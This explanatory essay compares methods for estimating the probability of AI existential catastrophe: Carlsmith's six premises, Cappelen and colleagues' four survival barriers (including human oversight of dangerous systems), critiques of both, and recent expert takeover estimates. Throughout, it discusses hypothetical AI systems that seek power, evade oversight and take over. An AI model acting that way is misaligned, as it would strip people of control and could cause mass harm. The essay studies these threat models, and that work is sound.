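Someone with a good estimate for every step of the argument would still have to combine the estimates into one probability. Philosophers have done this in two ways, by asking what has to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe or what has to go right for humanity to survive.

### What has to go wrong

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. The AI systems in question only have to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy, and make plans that take account of what power would let them do. They don't have to be superintelligences or come from an intelligence explosion.

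Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable price | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
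| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises, such as a takeover by a system that people built out of curiosity. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%.

Both figures are for existential catastrophe rather than extinction. Carlsmith defines this as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, and people could live through it. If we apply Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover to the 5.4% in the table, the chance that everyone dies is about 1.4%.

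AI progress has made the first two premises much easier to accept than they were in 2021. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives a total of about 10%. But his 40% for the premise about safe systems may now be too low, since he chose it partly because researchers would have 50 years to work on the problem. If powerful systems arrive decades earlier, researchers will have had less time, and raising that 40% to 60% brings the total to about 15%.

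A critic can reject almost any premise in the table. Thorstad notes that some philosophers would deny even the last one, for instance because they think our successors might be wiser than we are. The usual defenses of the premises about safe systems and power-seeking rely on instrumental convergence. If Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence are right, Carlsmith's 40% and 65% for those premises have too little support, but we still wouldn't know which numbers should replace them.

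### What has to go right

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four barriers to the destruction of humanity. The science might be too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to destroy us (a technical plateau). Humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). Powerful systems might have goals that lead them to leave people alone (alignment). Or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight).

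Humanity survives if any one barrier holds, so the risk is the chance that all four fail. The table shows how likely five imaginary people think each barrier is to hold if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
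| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who considers the risk small must be very confident about something. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance needs at least 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%. If the plateaus have only a 20% chance, which seems more reasonable after the progress of 2026, they need about 94% confidence.

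These figures cover a few thousand years, while Carlsmith's estimate runs only to 2070. Over such a long period, even a barrier that rarely fails is likely to fail eventually. A 0.1% chance of failure each year becomes an 86% chance of at least one failure over 2,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues also define the outcome differently from Carlsmith. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI governs and people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

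### The replies in *Philosophy of AI*

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, one of several replies published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues that the survival method may overestimate the risk because it misses unlisted ways to survive. For example, if there are many superintelligences, the aligned ones might restrain the misaligned ones. Adding a fifth barrier with a 50% chance of holding would halve every risk in the table. Carlsmith's premise method has the opposite bias because it misses unlisted ways for things to go wrong. Dung therefore treats the survival method's estimate as an upper bound and the premise method's as a lower bound, and recommends combining the two methods.

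Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they overestimate the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but a friend who stays away will usually have one of those reasons. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because we know the usual reasons for skipping a party from having seen many people do it, and nobody has seen a civilization survive superintelligence.

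Dung's bounds are also looser than they seem. They hold only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right, and Carlsmith's 5% and the pessimist's 66% are estimates for different outcomes over different periods.

Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the case against alignment is too weak. Svarc's comparison is that anyone who predicted that countries would destroy humanity would need to explain how, not just point out that they have conflicting goals and seek power. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter one another, which requires roughly comparable strength, and that people may be unable to deter a much stronger AI. They add that they never called successful alignment extremely unlikely.

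### Two errors in the multiplication

Splitting a claim into too many steps can give a misleading answer. If each step has an 80% probability, five steps give 33%, ten give 11% and twenty give about 1%. People are reluctant to put 99% on anything, so a long enough list of premises can make almost any claim look improbable. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. It can make catastrophe look improbable if the steps are barriers that must all fail, or survival look improbable if they are dangers that must all be avoided.

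To guard against this, Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises. Multiplying its probabilities, 65%, 35% and 20%, again gives about 5%. However, he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across versions, so the agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. He also warns that a short list can hide conditions that must hold.

The other error is to treat related steps as independent. Suppose that AI is either hard to control, in which case each of the four barriers has a 90% chance of failing, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. If both possibilities are equally likely, each barrier has a 50% chance of failing overall. Multiplying the four 50% chances together gives 6%, but the true risk that all four fail is 33%, the average of 66% if AI is hard to control and 0.01% if it is easy. If three barriers have failed, AI is almost certainly hard to control,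 so the fourth has about a 90% chance of failing too.

Both methods avoid this error in theory, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. But it is hard to imagine how much those events would change one's mind. To judge the fifth premise in Carlsmith's table, for example, a reader has to picture a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and the people who should have prevented it have failed.

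Related steps can also make catastrophe less likely. Carlsmith expects serious accidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Cappelen and colleagues point out that better oversight can therefore make a ban less likely. In their example, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040.

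A single figure can also hide much uncertainty. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% after allowing for this uncertainty, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. Even if he is right, the average risk could be much higher. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the risk is probably below 3%, but the average is 5.9%. The average matters more for deciding how much effort to put into prevention.

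### What people now say

People who state a probability of doom often mean different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes four: (1) the arrival of a particular capability, (2) the point after which human decisions no longer matter, (3) a visible takeover, and (4) the death of every person. Forecasts of automated AI research concern only the first.

Two recent estimates come from people with close ties to leading AI companies. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. In November, Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% in an interview on Patel's podcast, *Paul Christiano* (2026). Constantin's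 *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he spoke as a private citizen. His estimate for the next three years was near 50%, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) cites a survey of AI researchers in general.

| Who | Event | Period or condition | Probability |
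|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | No date | 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | Over 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano | Takeover | Within one year | About 10% |
| Christiano | Takeover | Within three years, if AI companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |
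| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with something like current methods | Nearly certain |

Christiano's estimate was an order of magnitude, "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If developers went ahead at full speed, he thought the risk would be significantly above 10% and the chance of superintelligence within the year would be about one in three. If nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence, these figures imply more than a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. In 2023 he thought a takeover had about even odds of killing billions of people. If he still thinks so, his 10% implies about a 5% chance of deaths on that scale within a year.

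Hubinger's figure is for extinction, so it is a stronger claim than a similar figure for takeover would be over the same ten years. The survey is harder to interpret because its question combined extinction with other extremely bad outcomes. The survey also predates most of the progress that alarmed Christiano.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds a superintelligence, so we should compare their near-certainty of extinction with the 10% that Carlsmith's figures give once his first two premises are true. Part of the gap arises because Carlsmith's systems could be much weaker than a superintelligence. The rest must come from different views on how hard alignment is, how far people could contain a failure, and whether anyone would survive a takeover. Someone who is nearly certain of extinction has to be nearly certain about all three, while someone who thinks the risk is close to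 zero needs to be nearly certain only that one premise is false.

Skeptics rarely argue for that much certainty. Thorstad, for example, argues only that the premises about power-seeking are unproven. Other disagreements concern earlier steps. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), another episode of Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They agree that this is not a huge difference and that the world needs a plan either way.

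### How much weight the figures can bear

These estimates are weak evidence about the size of the risk. A weather forecaster can check how accurate their 10% forecasts are against thousands of past ones, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

The estimates are not independent. Christiano cited METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was also the main reason the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Both became more worried in the same month, but treating these changes as separate evidence would partly count the same assessment twice. Carlsmith also says that the friends and colleagues he discusses AI risk with most are far more worried about it than a random group would be, and he expects this to distort his judgment in ways that are hard to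 correct.

Hubinger and Christiano may know things about unreleased models that the public doesn't, which is a reason to take their views on the pace of progress seriously. Such knowledge is less useful for predicting what a superintelligence would want, which nobody has been able to observe.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers at all. It notes that governments have to set priorities, and that they spend little time worrying about an alien invasion, which could also end humanity. The comparison is imperfect, because companies are spending billions of dollars to develop advanced AI and nobody is doing the same to bring aliens here. Still, nobody can reliably tell a 5% risk from a 15% one, so a policy that makes sense at only one of those figures has a poor foundation. Doing without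 numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because, as Carlsmith points out, our actions often amount to bets about the future even when we make no explicit forecast. For example, a government that takes no precautions is betting that the risk is small.
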